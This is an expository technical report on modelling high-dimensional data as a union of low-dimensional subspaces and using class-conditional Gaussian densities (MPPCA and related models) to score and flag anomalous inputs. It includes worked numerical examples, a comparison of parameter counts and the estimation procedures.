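# High-dimensional data as a union of low-dimensional subspaces, and the class-conditional density models built on it to detect anomalous inputs

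## What does it mean for data to lie near several low-dimensional subspaces?

The union-of-subspaces model is the assumption that the points of a high-dimensional dataset lie close to a few flat sets of low dimension, often one for each class of object, and that the rest of the space is almost empty. Researchers in computer vision and statistics have used it to sort unlabelled data into groups, compress images and find points that belong to no group. Adding a probability density for each class gives every new input a likelihood, and a detector can flag inputs with very low likelihood.

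That last use depends on three claims: the data is low-dimensional, its low-dimensional structure is flat and differs from class to class, and the inputs with low likelihood are the ones a user would want flagged. The first can be true without the second, and the first two can be true without the third.

"High-dimensional" refers to the number of coordinates in each data point, called the ambient dimension p. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is one point in a space with p = 3,072.

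### A line and a plane

Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, begin with an example in three-dimensional space. Some points lie on the vertical line where x₁ = x₂ = 0, and the others lie on the horizontal plane where x₃ = 0. With a little measurement error, the points form a thin needle passing through a thin disc. The line is a subspace of dimension 1, the plane is a subspace of dimension 2, and their union is the set of points in at least one of them. In this report, a class subspace is a flat set through the mean of its class, because real classes rarely centre on the origin. Textbooks often reserve "subspace" for flat sets through the origin and call the rest "affine".

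The mean μ of a class is its average position, here the origin for both classes. Variance along a direction is the average squared deviation from the mean in that direction. Suppose the plane's points have variance 4 along x₁ and along x₂, the line's points have variance 4 along x₃, and the error has variance 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from the mean, and it measures how much they vary together linearly. A class's covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The plane's matrix has 4, 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal, the line's has 0.01, 0.01 and 4, and every other entry is zero.

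The zeros appear only because the coordinates line up with the two subspaces, which they generally don't in real data. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the example of three cameras filming a ball on a spring. Each frame yields six numbers, two per camera, although the ball only moves back and forth along one line. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way to look for that line. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has p directions. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it, as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) explains. Keeping the first d directions gives the d-dimensional flat set with the smallest total squared distance to the points. These directions may not be the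 interesting ones, because PCA assumes that "large variance means signal", as Shlens points out.

The point (1, 2, 0.3) splits into a part inside the plane, (1, 2, 0), and a part outside it, (0, 0, 0.3). The outside part is the residual, and its length, 0.3, is the distance to the plane, or three standard deviations of the error. The residual for the line is (1, 2, 0), with a length of about 2.24, or 22 standard deviations. If the point belongs to either subspace, it clearly belongs to the plane.

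Residuals lie in the orthogonal complement, the set of all directions perpendicular to the subspace. The usual simplification is to assume that the noise there is spherical, with the same variance in every such direction. For the line, this means the needle has a round cross-section. For the plane it adds no constraint, because only one perpendicular direction is left. In an image space with p = 3,072 and a class subspace of dimension 12, the assumption is much stronger than in the drawing, because one variance has to describe all 3,060 remaining directions.

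### Four claims of different strength

Using a single PCA means assuming that all the data lies near one subspace, which is the strongest of the common assumptions about high-dimensional data. A union of subspaces is a weaker assumption because each class can have its own subspace, with its own orientation and dimension, though each subspace is still flat.

Under the manifold hypothesis, the data lie near a single manifold. Unlike a subspace, a manifold may curve, but it looks flat from close up, as a circle or the surface of a globe does. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, although the smallest flat set containing it is a plane. The hypothesis assumes that the intrinsic dimension is the same throughout the manifold. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues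 (2022) object to this assumption, arguing that one should not expect a handwritten 8 and a handwritten 1 to need the same number of factors to describe them. They propose a union of manifolds, in which separate pieces may have different dimensions. The differing dimensions are essential to the proposal because several separate manifolds of equal dimension count, mathematically, as one manifold.

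A single subspace is a special case of a union of subspaces, a single manifold, and a union of manifolds. Neither a union of subspaces nor a single manifold is a special case of the other, because the line and the plane together have no single dimension and no finite collection of lines makes a circle. A union of manifolds is the most general model and includes the others, with one exception. Brown and colleagues require the manifolds not to touch, which excludes the line and the plane because they cross at the origin.

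Rotating, shifting, scaling or thickening a handwritten digit moves its image along a curved set. Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, cite earlier work that puts the dimension of this set at 7, and other work that approximates such sets well with 12-dimensional subspaces. The flat approximation needs only five more dimensions here, but a more strongly curved class with the same intrinsic dimension could need a far larger subspace. A low estimate of intrinsic dimension therefore supports the first of the three claims, that the data are low-dimensional, but does not settle the second.

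### Why one global fit can miss the structure

Suppose an analyst does not know that the example has two classes, pools equal numbers of points from the line and the plane, and runs one PCA. The pooled variance along x₁ is the average of 4 and 0.01, which is 2.005, and it is the same along x₂ and x₃. All three eigenvalues are therefore equal, so PCA cannot distinguish the pooled data from a round ball, and there is no direction to discard.

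A detector built on the pooled fit has the same problem. The point (2, 0, 2) is at distance 2 from both the line and the plane, which is 20 standard deviations of the error, so points like it should never occur. The point (2, 2, 0) is an ordinary member of the plane. Both points are equally far from the common mean, and the pooled covariance is the same in all directions, so the detector gives them the same score.

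The example was constructed to make the eigenvalues exactly equal, but the mechanism is general, because the dimensions of subspaces that point in different directions add up. Ten digits with a 12-dimensional subspace each can span as many as 120 dimensions, before counting the differences between their means, and a thousand such classes could fill a space of several thousand dimensions. *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) gives this as the reason methods that fit a single subspace cannot handle several. This is less of a problem when classes share most of their directions, or when the combined span is still small compared with p. A global PCA then finds a low-dimensional region and will catch anomalies outside it, but it still misses points that lie inside the joint span but near no class.

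### Where the idea came from

The first reasons to expect such structure came from computer vision. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, list three cases in which the data of one class lie in a low-dimensional subspace: the tracks of points on a rigid object moving through a video, photographs of one face under changing light, and copies of one handwritten digit. Data from a video with several moving objects, or from an album with several faces, therefore lie in a union of subspaces. Recovering the subspaces from unlabelled points is called subspace clustering.

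In work submitted to a journal in 2004, Vidal and colleagues described the task as a chicken-and-egg problem. If the grouping were known, PCA on each group would give the subspaces, and if the subspaces were known, each point could be assigned to the nearest one, but the analyst starts with neither. Most methods of the time started with a guess and alternated between the two steps, so a bad first guess could spoil the result. Vidal and colleagues used algebra instead. Every point in the example satisfies x₁x₃ = 0 and x₂x₃ = 0, whether it comes from the line or the plane, so one can fit equations like these to the whole dataset before grouping the points. Another family of methods assumes a Gaussian distribution inside each subspace, and later detectors use the density from that family.

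Much of this difficulty disappears for a classifier's training data, because the labels already group the points and PCA can be applied to each class separately. But a class may still lie near more than one subspace. For example, photographs of dogs taken from the front and from the side may well need two.

Statisticians arrived at the same model because they were short of data. A Gaussian density for each class needs a full covariance matrix, and the number of entries to estimate grows with the square of the dimension p. *High-Dimensional Data Clustering*, by Bouveyron, Girard and Schmid, justifies a simpler model by the "empty space" phenomenon. If each of 20 axes is cut into ten intervals, the space has 10²⁰ cells, and a billion data points can occupy at most one cell in a hundred billion. The paper concludes that one can assume the data lie near subspaces of lower dimension. The argument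 is a good reason to want a model with fewer parameters, but it is weak evidence for this particular model, because points scattered completely at random would also leave almost all the cells empty.

Bouveyron and colleagues point out that reducing the dimension of the whole dataset first can lose information that separates the groups, since the groups usually lie in different subspaces. Their model therefore keeps all p directions and describes the small variances outside each class subspace with a single number. This makes it possible to detect a point that lies far from every class subspace, even along directions that an initial dimension reduction would have discarded.

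Researchers adopted the idea for anomaly detection because it defines an outlier. You et al. assume that normal points come from an unknown number of unknown subspaces, and they define an outlier as any point outside the union of those subspaces. Soltanolkotabi and Candès had earlier proposed a test that doesn't require fitting the subspaces explicitly. The test writes each point as a weighted sum of the other points, keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This total is at most of the order of √d for a point in a d-dimensional subspace and of the order of √p for an outlier, so a threshold between the two separates them. For d = 9 and p = 900, √d is 3 and √p is 30.

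Their guarantee covers outliers spread uniformly over a sphere, which are easy to detect because a random direction in 900 dimensions almost never comes close to a 9-dimensional subspace. But a real anomaly may have much in common with normal data. The setting also differs, because both methods clean a dataset that already contains outliers, whereas a detector that screens inputs to a trained classifier usually learns from normal data alone and must then test inputs that arrive later.

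### Anomalous inputs and measures of detection

Such a detector can work on the raw input or on features that a neural network computes from it. The network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced by a chosen layer is the input's feature vector, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. The definitions above still apply, with p now the number of units in that layer.

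An out-of-distribution input, one of the two most important kinds of anomalous input, comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out standard tasks for detecting these inputs and showed that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide when taken at face value. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Experimenters usually take their anomalies from a second dataset. For example, they train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then test it on house numbers from SVHN, as *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. A detection result therefore applies to a particular pair of datasets, and a different pair may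 give a very different result.

An adversarial input is a normal input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err, for instance by changing pixels to lower the correct class's score. Because it starts close to the normal data, the alteration may not move it far from the class subspace, so a method that detects out-of-distribution inputs may still miss adversarial ones.

In either case the detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. But a deployed detector uses a single threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, so researchers report FPR95, the share of anomalies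 that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

A detector can look good by AUROC and poor by FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the method of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which uses the network's highest class probability as its score. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and crops from TinyImageNet as anomalies, the AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the anomalies were accepted as normal. When the normal data was CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and the anomalies were pure noise, the AUROC was 81.8%, but the FPR95 was 95.4%, which is no better than guessing.

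FPR95 also has a second definition. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues, but *MorphSNN* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) use the term for the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. The two values can differ widely. Suppose 90% of anomalies score above every normal input and the other 10% are indistinguishable from normal inputs. FPR95 is 9.5% under the first definition. Under the second, the detector must catch half of the indistinguishable anomalies, which means flagging half of all normal inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. The AUROC is 95% in both cases.

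None of these figures depends on how common anomalies are, and *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can overstate performance when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every anomaly in the data.

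## How does this picture become a density that can score a new input?

Distance to the nearest subspace can serve as a score, but it ignores where along the subspace a point lies. In the example of the line and the plane, the point (0, 0, 50) lies on the line, so its residual is zero. Yet the line's points have a standard deviation of 2, and this one is 25 standard deviations from their mean. Distance alone also doesn't account for some classes being noisier than others. A probability density handles both problems because it measures each deviation relative to the class's variance in that direction.

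Ordinary PCA finds directions but doesn't define a density. In *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, Tipping and Bishop (1999) blame this gap for the variety of ad hoc methods others had proposed for combining several PCAs. They derive a version of PCA that has a density. One use they list is measuring a new point's "degree of novelty" by its density, as an anomaly detector needs to do.

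### One Gaussian per class

Bouveyron and colleagues give each class k a Gaussian density with its own mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k, and then restrict the eigenvalues of Σ_k. The d_k largest, a_k1 to a_kd_k, may all differ. The other p − d_k must all equal a single smaller number, b_k. In symbols,

Σ_k = Q_k Δ_k Q_kᵀ

where the columns of Q_k are the eigenvectors, and Δ_k is a diagonal matrix with the entries a_k1, …, a_kd_k followed by p − d_k copies of b_k. The first d_k eigenvectors, drawn from μ_k, span the class subspace. The plane in the earlier example has d = 2, a₁ = a₂ = 4 and b = 0.01, and the line has d = 1, a₁ = 4 and b = 0.01. The surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, long inside the subspace and thin and round outside it.

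Tipping and Bishop arrive at nearly the same model by describing how a data point comes about. First pick a class at random, with probability π_k equal to that class's share of the data. Then draw d independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, collect them in a vector z, and compute

x = W_k z + μ_k + ε

where the p × d matrix W_k maps z into the class subspace and ε is spherical noise with variance σ_k². The covariance of x is W_k W_kᵀ + σ_k² I, where I is the identity matrix. The noise spreads in every direction, including those inside the subspace, so each in-subspace variance is the variance of the signal plus σ_k². That is why the a_kj are always larger than b_k, which is σ_k² under another name.

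The noise term also makes the picture usable as a density. With b_k = 0, every point off the subspace is impossible, however close it is, and real inputs never lie exactly on a subspace. Tipping and Bishop note that the density is undefined in this limit. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a mixture with no noise term, which is convenient for deriving a denoising method.

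The model still assumes that each class is an ellipsoid, so it will fit a class badly if the class is lopsided or curved inside its subspace. According to *Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces* (2026), most extensions keep this restriction. The model in that paper allows much more general shapes, but its likelihood is intractable. This is a serious drawback for an anomaly detector, which uses the likelihood as its score.

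### Relatives and their parameter counts

Several familiar models differ from this one only in what they assume about Σ_k. If d_k = p − 1, the single noise variance describes just one direction, so it restricts nothing and each class has a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. If all classes also share the same matrix, this becomes the tied-covariance model. If d_k = 0, each class has a spherical Gaussian. *High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (Bouveyron, Girard and Schmid, 2007) applies the model to labelled data and shows that the first two cases correspond to quadratic and linear discriminant analysis, respectively.

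Tipping and Bishop's mixture of probabilistic principal component analysers (MPPCA) is the case in which every class has the same dimension d. The solution for W_k in their 1999 paper gives each in-subspace direction its own variance, although *PCA Reduced Gaussian Mixture Models with Applications in Superresolution* (Hertrich, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes MPPCA as requiring these variances to be equal. Hertrich and colleagues' own model is less restrictive in that it lets a class's variance along some in-subspace directions be smaller than the noise variance outside the subspace.

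A mixture of factor analysers has the same W_k but gives every coordinate its own noise variance. *Simplifying Flow Matching Transformations with Low-Rank Mixture Models* (2026), which uses MPPCA as the starting distribution for a generative model, calls this diagonal noise, in contrast to MPPCA's isotropic noise. The difference matters most when the coordinates have different units. Tipping and Bishop show that factor analysis keeps its form when one coordinate is rescaled, say from metres to millimetres, while probabilistic PCA doesn't. Probabilistic PCA instead keeps its form under rotations. Isotropic noise is therefore easier to defend for pixels, which share a unit, than for data that combine temperatures and pressures.

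In practice, these models differ in how many numbers one has to estimate. Bouveyron and colleagues compare them for 4 classes in 100 dimensions, with 10-dimensional class subspaces. Every model needs 400 numbers for the four means and 3 for the class weights (the fourth follows because the weights sum to one).

Most of the remaining parameters describe the orientation of the subspaces. The first direction is a vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions, which leaves 99 free parameters. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves 98, and so on down to 90 for the tenth. That makes 945 per class and 3,780 across the four classes. Adding 40 in-subspace variances, 4 noise variances and 4 subspace dimensions brings the model's total to 4,231.

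| Model | Covariance assumption | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | A separate, unrestricted matrix per class | 20,603 |
| Tied covariance | One unrestricted matrix for all classes | 5,453 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | A subspace per class, with a noise variance for each coordinate | 4,623 |
| Class subspaces of differing dimension | A subspace, dimension and noise variance per class | 4,231 |
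| MPPCA | The same, with the dimension fixed in advance | 4,227 |
| Tied low-dimensional covariance | One set of directions and variances for all classes | 1,360 |
| Diagonal covariance | A variance for each coordinate of each class | 803 |
| Spherical covariance | One variance per class | 407 |

The parameter count for factor analysers follows from a formula in *Spatial Covariance Constraints for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026). The tied model gives every class the same shape, but it still needs more parameters than the class-subspace model because its single unrestricted covariance matrix has 5,050 of them.

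The gap widens as p grows, because the number of free parameters in the subspace models increases only linearly with p. For 32 by 32 colour images, where p = 3,072, a full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million free parameters per class, while one restricted to a 12-dimensional subspace model has about 37,000.

Having fewer parameters doesn't help if the restrictions are wrong, as the two smallest models in the table show. The axes of a diagonal Gaussian must line up with the coordinate axes, so it can't represent correlations between coordinates. Tipping and Bishop fitted 500 noisy points along a three-dimensional spiral with eight diagonal Gaussians, and then with eight of their own components, which have only one more variance parameter each. The average log density per point rose from −2.72 to −1.43, so the density was typically about 3.6 times as high.

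Bouveyron and colleagues (2007) compared the larger models in simulations. They drew data from three classes with subspaces of dimension 2, 5 and 10, trained the classifiers on 250 points, and raised the ambient dimension from 15 to 100. Their classifier's accuracy stayed close to the best possible throughout. The full-covariance classifier matched it in low dimensions but did badly in higher ones. The tied-covariance classifier gave poor results because it can't represent subspaces that differ by class.

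That test favoured the model, because the data came from the model itself. Their clustering paper also reports a test on data that violated its assumption: three Gaussians in 50 dimensions whose covariance matrices had no run of nearly equal small eigenvalues. Their model grouped the points as well as the full-covariance model when there were more than 1,500 of them, and better when there were fewer. Below 500 points, its performance fell to the level of the diagonal and spherical models. So the restriction can help even when it is false, if there are too few points to estimate the full matrix well. But this result is about clustering, and a detector depends on the density far from the clusters, where a wrong noise variance does more harm.

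In *Parsimonious Gaussian mixture models with piecewise-constant eigenvalue profiles*, Szwagier, Mattei and colleagues (2025) allow any run of neighbouring eigenvalues to share a value. MPPCA is the special case in which only the smallest eigenvalues are equal. They argue that datasets are rarely large enough to tell all the eigenvalues apart, so merging close ones loses little likelihood and removes many parameters.

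### From density to score

The density of class k at a point x is that of any Gaussian:

f_k(x) = (2π)^(−p/2) · det(Σ_k)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

Taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2 removes the exponential and the fractions. It also reverses the direction, so that a higher score means a less likely point:

−2 log f_k(x) = (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k) + log det Σ_k + p log 2π

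The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. To evaluate it, we write the deviation x − μ_k in eigenvector coordinates, z = Q_kᵀ(x − μ_k), where z_j is the deviation along the j-th eigenvector. The covariance matrix is diagonal in these coordinates, so its inverse divides each z_j² by the variance in that direction. The first d_k directions contribute the sum of z_j² / a_kj. The remaining directions all have variance b_k, so together they contribute r_k² / b_k, where r_k is the length of the residual.

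The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of the log a_kj plus (p − d_k) log b_k. Putting the pieces together,

−2 log f_k(x) = Σ_j z_j² / a_kj + r_k² / b_k + Σ_j log a_kj + (p − d_k) log b_k + p log 2π

with both sums running from 1 to d_k. The last term is the same for every class and every point, so a detector can drop it.

The residual can be computed without finding the p − d_k noise directions. By Pythagoras, its square is the squared length of x − μ_k minus the squared length of the part inside the subspace, or r_k² = ‖x − μ_k‖² − Σ_j z_j². For an image with p = 3,072 and d_k = 12, scoring a point against a class takes 12 projections and one squared length. This also avoids inverting a sample covariance matrix, which is impossible when a class has fewer training points than dimensions.

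*Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection* (Moghaddam and Pentland, 1995) had derived the same split for a single class and used it to find faces and facial features in photographs. Its density is the product of two independent Gaussians, one for the position inside the subspace and one for the residual. In a test on about 7,000 photographs, the density with a 5-dimensional subspace located 95% of left eyes, with nearly a hundred times fewer false alarms than simple template matching at the same detection rate. The task was to find members of a class among other image patches, but the decision has the same form as in anomaly detection, where a point is accepted if its density is high enough.

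If a class has several clusters inside its subspace, a mixture can replace the ellipsoidal Gaussian there, with the residual term unchanged. The model can still score new inputs. This is useful because the mixture only has to be fitted in d dimensions, where there may be enough data.

### What each term penalises

The in-subspace term, Σ_j z_j² / a_kj, penalises inputs that vary unusually far along the directions in which the class normally varies. For a class of handwritten digits that normally vary in slant, it would be large for a digit with an extreme slant. Under the line's density, this term is 50² / 4 = 625 for the point (0, 0, 50), although the point's residual is zero.

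Tipping and Bishop showed the effect of dropping the term by sampling 500 noisy points from a hemisphere and fitting 12 two-dimensional planes to them, once with their mixture and once with a method that assigns each point to the plane with the smallest residual. Because planes extend forever, the plane with the smallest residual may be centred far from the point. The second method therefore assigned scattered, unconnected patches of points to some planes. In the mixture, each component covered a single region because its density falls with distance from its mean.

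The residual term, r_k² / b_k, penalises variation outside the class's subspace, and dividing by a small b_k makes it sensitive to even slight variation there. With a = 4 and b = 0.01, a given squared distance is penalised 400 times as heavily outside the subspace as inside it.

The single noise variance is accurate only if the noise is the same in all directions. Suppose half the noise directions have a true variance of 0.001 and the other half 0.019. Their average is 0.01, so r² / 0.01 is right on average for normal points. But a deviation of 0.1 in any of these directions counts as one standard deviation in the score, when it is actually more than three in a low-variance direction and less than one in a high-variance direction. Anomalies that show up in the low-variance directions will therefore be harder to detect than they need to be.

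The model also assumes that all members of a class are equally noisy. *HeMPPCAT* (Xu, Balzano and Fessler, 2023) tested cases where they aren't, by adding artificial noise at three levels to the tracks of points on moving objects in 155 videos and then assigning test tracks to objects. On the noisiest tracks, MPPCA had an error rate of 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for choosing the nearest subspace. A version that sets the noise variance by the sample's noise group instead of its class reduced the error rate to 20.1%, but it requires knowing each sample's noise group. A wrong noise variance can therefore make the density perform worse than distance alone.

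The two logarithmic terms, Σ_j log a_kj + (p − d_k) log b_k, penalise a class for being spread out and don't depend on x. A density must integrate to one, so a class that covers more volume must have lower density near its centre. Without these terms, increasing a class's variances would improve its score at every point. With only one class, they add the same constant to every score and can't change which inputs the detector flags. They also have no effect in the tied-covariance model, where they are equal for all classes and the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean plus a small correction for class weights. They matter when classes have different variances, and since p − d_k is large, even a modest difference in b_k has a large effect.

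### Combining the classes

A new input arrives without a label, so the detector has to combine the scores of all classes. Let K_k(x) = −2 log(π_k f_k(x)), which is the class score plus −2 log π_k. The added term penalises rare classes slightly. It is 2.8 for a class with a quarter of the data and 9.2 for a class with a hundredth.

A detector can score a new input with the full mixture density, f(x) = Σ_k π_k f_k(x), which sums the contributions of all classes, or with only the smallest K_k, the score of the best class. Bouveyron and colleagues' classifier picks the class with the smallest K_k, and a detector can threshold that value.

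Choosing between the sum and its largest term makes little difference in high dimensions. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most C times that term, where C is the number of classes, so the two scores differ by at most 2 log C. That is 2.8 for four classes and 13.8 for a thousand, and the scores differ by that much only when all classes fit the point equally well. Usually one class contributes almost all of the sum. Differences of 50 or 100 between class scores are common when p is 100, and a difference of 50 means that one density is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times the other.

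A different quantity from the same model is much less suitable. The posterior probability that x belongs to class k, given that it belongs to one of the classes, is

P(k | x) = 1 / Σ_l exp(½(K_k(x) − K_l(x)))

with the sum over all classes l. Bouveyron and colleagues suggest it as a way to spot doubtful classifications, and for points between two classes it works. But it depends only on the differences between the scores. If a point scores 10,000 under one class and 10,100 under every other, it is wildly unlikely under all of them, and the posterior for the first class is still practically 1. A classifier's confidence is a number of this kind, which is one reason it can be high even for random noise. An anomaly detector needs the scores themselves.

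### A worked example

An example class has p = 100, d = 10, b = 0.01, and all ten in-subspace variances equal to 4. Equal in-subspace variances are a simplification, but apparently a mild one. When Bouveyron and colleagues simulated data with equal and unequal in-subspace variances, their selection criterion usually selected the equal-variance version of the model, even for the data with unequal variances.

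For a normal point, each squared deviation divided by its variance averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the ten in-subspace directions contribute about 10 to the score and the 90 noise directions about 90. The first two terms add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The squared distance from the mean is about 40 inside the subspace and 0.9 outside it, so the noise directions account for about 2% of the squared distance but 90% of the score.

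The remaining terms are 10 log 4 = 13.9, 90 log 0.01 = −414.5 and 100 log 2π = 183.8, which bring the average score to about −117. A negative score means the density is above 1, which is normal when the density is concentrated in a small volume. Only comparisons between scores matter, and for a single class the first two terms are enough. A threshold of about 124 on their sum accepts 95% of normal points.

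If a normal point moves a distance of 1 in a random direction, on average 90% of the move's squared length falls in the 90 noise directions. This adds 0.9 to the squared residual and 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 to the score, while the part of the move within the subspace adds only 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. The shifted points score about 190 on average, with a standard deviation of about 24, and fewer than 1% stay below the threshold.

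The same move of length 1 inside the subspace adds only 1 / 4 = 0.25 to the score. The share of points above the threshold rises from 5% to about 5.2%, so the detector effectively can't detect the change. A move inside the subspace would need a length of about 19 to add 90 to the score. The success of this kind of detector therefore depends heavily on whether real anomalies leave the subspace.

Leaving the subspace isn't always enough, either. A move of 0.3 along a single noise direction is three standard deviations in that direction, which looked like a clear deviation in the three-dimensional example. Here it adds 9 to a score whose standard deviation is 14 for normal points, so ordinary noise in the other 89 directions makes it hard to detect. The effect grows with dimension. With p = 3,072 and the same b, the score of normal points has a standard deviation of about 78. A point would then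 have to move about 11 standard deviations along one noise direction to reach the 95% threshold on average. The random move of length 1 would still add about 100, but it would no longer stand out clearly.

### Adding a noisy class

Suppose there is a second class, equally common, with the same mean, subspace and in-subspace variances, but with b = 0.04. Two of the terms change. The residual term becomes 25r² instead of 100r², and the logarithmic term becomes 90 log 0.04 = −289.7 instead of −414.5. The second class therefore starts with a handicap of 124.8 and pays a quarter as much for any residual. The two scores are equal when

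100r² − 25r² = 124.8

which gives r² ≈ 1.66. Below this value the first class has the higher density, and above it the second does.

This rule classifies normal points very well. The squared residual averages about 0.9 for the first class, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and about 3.6 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.54, so hardly any normal points fall on the wrong side of the 1.66 threshold.

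However, the second class causes a problem for anomaly detection. Moving a member of the first class by 1 in a random direction, as before, gives it a squared residual of about 1.8. This is over the boundary, so the second class becomes its best class. The point scores 190 under the first class and 180 under the second (10 for the in-subspace term, 45 for the residual and 124.8 for the handicap), leaving out the terms that both classes share and measuring from the first class's logarithmic terms. Ordinary members of the second class score about 225 on the same scale, so the anomaly has a higher density than half the normal data.

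The threshold must also rise, from 124 to about 243, to accept 95% of all normal points, half of them from each class. For a point with an average in-subspace term, adding the noisy class to the first raises the squared residual above which the point is flagged from about 1.14 to about 4.3.

Setting a separate threshold for each class wouldn't catch the shifted point. The density assigns it to the second class, where its first two terms sum to only 55, compared with about 100 for normal members. The point is more than three standard deviations too close to the subspace for a genuine member of that class, but a detector that flags only high scores will accept it.

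The two classes here share a mean and a subspace, which is the worst case. If the noisy class lay elsewhere, a point near the first class would usually have a larger residual from the second class's subspace, and the boundary would move outwards. But an anomaly about equally far from several subspaces tends to be assigned to the class with the largest b_k, because a larger b_k means a smaller penalty for distance.

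## How are the subspaces, their dimensions and the noise level estimated?

The worked examples took each class's mean, subspace and variances as given, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from a finite sample. The noise variance b_k needs the most care, because an error in it changes the score of every input.

### With labels

If the training data have labels, each class needs only one eigendecomposition. The analyst computes the mean of the n_k points in class k and their sample covariance matrix W_k, and sorts the eigenvalues of W_k from largest to smallest, λ_k1, λ_k2 and so on. For a chosen dimension d_k, Bouveyron and colleagues derive the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the values that give the training data the highest density:

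- The class subspace runs through the mean along the eigenvectors with the d_k largest eigenvalues.
- Each in-subspace variance a_kj equals λ_kj.
- The noise variance b_k is the average of the other p − d_k eigenvalues.

To see why, let s_j be the sample variance along direction j and v_j the model's variance there. Up to a constant, −2 times the log likelihood of the class is

n_k Σ_j (log v_j + s_j / v_j)

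Each term is smallest at v_j = s_j, so the estimate of each a_kj is the corresponding s_j. The noise directions must share one value, b_k, which is best set to the average of their s_j. The likelihood is highest when the subspace contains the directions with the largest sample variances, because the formula divides a direction's sample variance by a_kj inside the subspace and by the smaller b_k outside it.

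One can average the small eigenvalues without computing them. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so

b_k = (tr W_k − λ_k1 − … − λ_kd_k) / (p − d_k)

The example class from the last section had p = 100, ten in-subspace variances of 4 and b = 0.01, so its trace is 40.9. Subtracting 40 and dividing by 90 recovers b = 0.01.

The method also doesn't need the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, because the score computes the residual with the Pythagorean theorem. This helps because those eigenvectors are unstable. When two directions have nearly the same variance, replacing a few training points can rotate the estimated eigenvectors by a large angle, and under spherical noise all p − d_k noise directions have exactly the same variance. Rotations among the noise directions don't affect the model, which uses only the space those directions span together.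 Computing only the leading eigenvectors also saves time. On a dataset with 1,024 dimensions, Bouveyron and colleagues cut the computing time by a factor of 60 this way.

### Without labels

Without labels, or when one class contains several clusters, the analyst again needs the subspaces to assign points to them, and needs the assignments to estimate the subspaces. The Gaussian model is usually fitted with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

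The expectation step uses the posterior formula from the last section to compute the probability that each point belongs to each group under the current parameters. Suppose the current guess for the line and the plane is correct and the two are equally common. The point (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) lies close to where they cross. Its score K is about −5.8 for the line and −0.8 for the plane, so its probability of belonging to the line is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 92%.

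The maximisation step refits every group with these probabilities as weights. The example point counts as 0.92 of a point for the line and 0.08 of a point for the plane. A group's size n_k is the sum of its weights, and its share π_k is n_k divided by the total number of points. Its mean and covariance matrix are weighted averages. The remaining parameters come from the same eigendecomposition as in the labelled case. The expectation step then uses the new parameters, and the two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

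EM can stop at a local optimum, so its result depends on the starting guess. Trapote, García-Escudero and Mayo-Iscar (2026), in *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions*, start a related algorithm from 250 random guesses, run two iterations on each, and continue with only the five best. Each guess needs d_k + 2 points per group, drawn at random, compared with p + 1 for a full covariance matrix. For two groups in 200 dimensions with subspaces of dimension 10 and 5, that is 19 points instead of 402. A guess works best when the points drawn for each group all come from one group, which is far more likely with 19 points than with 402.

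### Choosing the dimension

Maximizing the likelihood alone can't determine d_k, because a larger subspace always fits the training data at least as well. A common rule keeps the fewest directions that reach a fixed share of the total variance, say 95%. In the example class, nine directions hold 88% of the variance and ten hold 98%, so the rule correctly keeps ten. But a 99% threshold would keep 60 directions, 50 of which are pure noise.

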